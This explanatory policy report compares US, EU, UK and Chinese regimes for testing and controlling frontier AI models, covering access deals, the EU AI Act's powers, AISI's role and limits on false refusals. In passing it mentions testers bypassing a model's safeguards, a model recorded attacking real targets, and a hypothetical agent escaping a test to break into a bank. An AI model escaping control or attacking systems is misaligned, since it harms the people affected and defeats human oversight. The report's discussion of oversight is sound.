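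Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members. India's software industry association, Nasscom, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used all over the world. The June expansion included some Indian organisations. In November, Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, less than two weeks after the model's release. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the company did not say which security uses Anthropic had approved or what it had done with the model.

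If Anthropic's account is right, a foreign business can now get access to the company's newest restricted model by applying to its verification programme. This resembles the trusted-partners idea applied to companies, except that Anthropic does the vetting and no treaty or other agreement stops the US government from intervening.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER bill. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

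- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The last duty concerns theft of or tampering with the model. Misuse of the model for hacking falls under systemic risk, and the details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including offensive hacking. The others are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

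A signatory sets an acceptable level for each risk in advance and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Its safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking. It must normally bring in independent evaluators and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

These commitments go further than anything in US federal law, but the company still sets its own limits. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, Anthropic could have reported that the risk was still acceptable after a bypass into the safety margin. The AI Office would then have had to show why that was wrong, which would have required technical staff able to repeat the test.

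Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU AI Act binds all five companies whether or not they signed. Its lighter rules for open-source developers do not cover models with systemic risk, so a Chinese company that offers an open-source model of this kind in Europe has the same duties. Those duties would be much harder to enforce against a company with no European business after people have downloaded its model.

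### The Commission's new powers

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now act in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer, including on security.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
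4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe up to $150 million.

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or sought a recall, which is unsurprising after four months.

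If Amazon's researchers brought their finding to Brussels today, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for the evidence and test Fable 5 before deciding anything. Anthropic would have a right to be heard and could challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. That is far more protection than the company had in June, but in an emergency the procedure could be as slow as a court hearing unless the developer acted voluntarily.

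The Act does little to help a government get access to a model. The Commission's powers apply to models that developers place on the European market, and Anthropic did not initially offer Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. Even for a model sold in Europe, the power to check compliance does not clearly entitle ENISA to use the model to find flaws in European software. The EU therefore had to negotiate for months like any other customer.

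The Commission regulates companies from which it also wants favours. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on July 1 that the EU looked forward to more talks on Mythos, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". No public evidence links the delay to European regulation. Still, a developer that expects a difficult investigation has some reason to keep its most restricted models out of Europe.

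### Britain's testers

The UK set up AISI in 2023. It is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates the leading models, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Its staff have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and recorded Mythos 5 attacking real targets during an exercise, so their findings matter beyond Britain. But developers give AISI their models under voluntary agreements. It can publish its results and advise ministers, but it cannot require developers to hand over a model or stop them from releasing one.

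In September, Anthropic did not let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave similar US organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. UK officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

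The interruption was only partial. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, shortly before the news about Mythos 5.1, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and a recent summit with King Charles III. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

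The American position has some logic, because every extra organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place someone could steal it from. US officials may also want to know what a model can do before a foreign government does. But sequential reviews take longer, and fewer testers have fewer chances to find a bypass. A third team's results would have been useful when the NSA and CAISI reportedly disagreed about Fable 5 in June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

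### The argument over a frontier AI law

Narayan also promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. The changes would cover identifying, reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Any reporting duty might fall only on the victims of incidents, such as operators of essential services.

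The British government soon tabled a broader clause that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passes it, AISI's access could be required by law instead of depending on companies' goodwill.

On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no controls on how companies use models internally, and no "power to stop". The committee also wants stronger safeguards before irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, belong to the governing Labour Party, so the government cannot easily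 dismiss the report as opposition politics.

The case against a stronger law is partly economic. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine (*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*) that heavy-handed regulation could stifle British competitiveness. Britain also has limited leverage, because it has no leading developer of its own and a company that disliked the rules could delay its British release. If the White House told a company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would probably obey Washington, where it has far more to lose.

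Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to reduce this conflict through an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants countries to agree that people must stay in control of AI, that developers must disclose risks and incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check their work. He also offered other countries the institute's expertise. Because the G20 includes China as well as the United States, an agreement there would be harder to reach than at the G7 but more useful.

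### China's rules and its open-weight models

China requires a security assessment before release for some generative AI services, but it focuses on dangers other than malicious code and prompt injection. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must complete the assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments deals mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

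The Chinese standard limits false refusals as well as harmful answers, which American developers could learn from. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. No published rule in the US, the EU or the UK appears to set a similar limit on false refusals for Fable 5 or its rivals. But the Chinese questions are mostly about sensitive social and political subjects, so a good score is weak evidence that a model would refuse to write malicious code.

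The measures exempt companies that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they would probably not cover an internal test like the one at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach. They also do not control what people abroad do with a downloaded model. This helps explain how a Chinese company can satisfy its own regulator and still release a model as useful to attackers as GLM-5.3.

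China's other relevant rule dates from 2021 and covers software vulnerabilities. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. People may not publish tools designed to exploit flaws, or pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rule speeds up repairs, but Western security analysts fear that it also gives Chinese intelligence services early notice of flaws. If AI tools greatly increase the number of flaws companies find, the ministry will receive many more reports.

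After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on September 25 that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel could be valuable after the events of the summer. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But neither side has publicly committed to joint testing of safeguards or to limiting the release of open-weight models.

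### Should governments test the safeguards?

| | Who tests | Can the government stop a model? | What the tests mainly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and the NSA, if the developer agrees | No general power, though Commerce used export controls in June | Hacking and other national-security risks |
| European Union | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | The Commission can ask for a recall and fine a developer that refuses | Four systemic risks, including hacking |
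| United Kingdom | AISI, if the developer agrees | No | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and agents' conduct |
| China | The provider or an assessor it hires, before registration | Regulators can keep a public service from launching | Mostly forbidden content |

None of these governments now leaves safety entirely to the companies, but they disagree about who should do the testing and what should happen after the tests. AISI's record of getting past safeguards quickly is the best argument for having governments do the testing. The Commission has much stronger legal powers but no comparable public record of testing hacking safeguards. Its first evaluation will show how those powers work in practice better than the text of the Act does.

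A test can also be too narrow, as China's is. Chinese companies must pass it before launching a public AI service, yet several of their models help attackers with little resistance. A British or European law that simply required "testing" could have the same weakness unless it required testers to try to break the safeguards against hacking.

### Is dependence on American models the danger?

Macron and Modi treated the June order as evidence that dependence itself is dangerous. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, said at the summit that the main question for other countries was control over their AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere argued that relying on a few American companies damages economic resilience and national sovereignty. Both sell alternatives to American models, but the shutdown had just supported their argument.

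The order also worked against American policy. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Brookings Institution), Kerry (2026) points out that the administration wants to export American AI and that other countries were already frustrated with US technology and keen to build their own. Trump, by contrast, told Axios that the US was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially.

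Buying from several American companies would not remove the risk. Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber helped the Commission while it waited for Mythos. But in late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request, so Washington can restrict more than one supplier at once.

Building a domestic model is slow and expensive. The Commission plans AI "gigafactories" and laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies, although critics say Europe is years behind. In the meantime, a hospital that switched to a much weaker European model to gain independence would be less able to find flaws in its own software. British experience suggests that this loss could be serious, as government teams there used frontier AI in internal exercises to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed.

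Most governments have tried to keep access to American models while preparing to lose it. Von der Leyen said at Évian that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and the following week the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help shape the controls instead of having them imposed. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere described governments as working with the American system where they can and building around it otherwise.

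Open-weight models are the cheapest way for other governments to reduce their dependence on American AI. The US government cannot switch off a copy of GLM-5.3 on a hospital's own server, and a hospital checking its own software has little need for safeguards against its own staff. But the hospital would have to trust a Chinese model with sensitive code and test the model for hidden behaviour. Governments that encourage open-weight releases to gain independence also give attackers a model that no company can withdraw.
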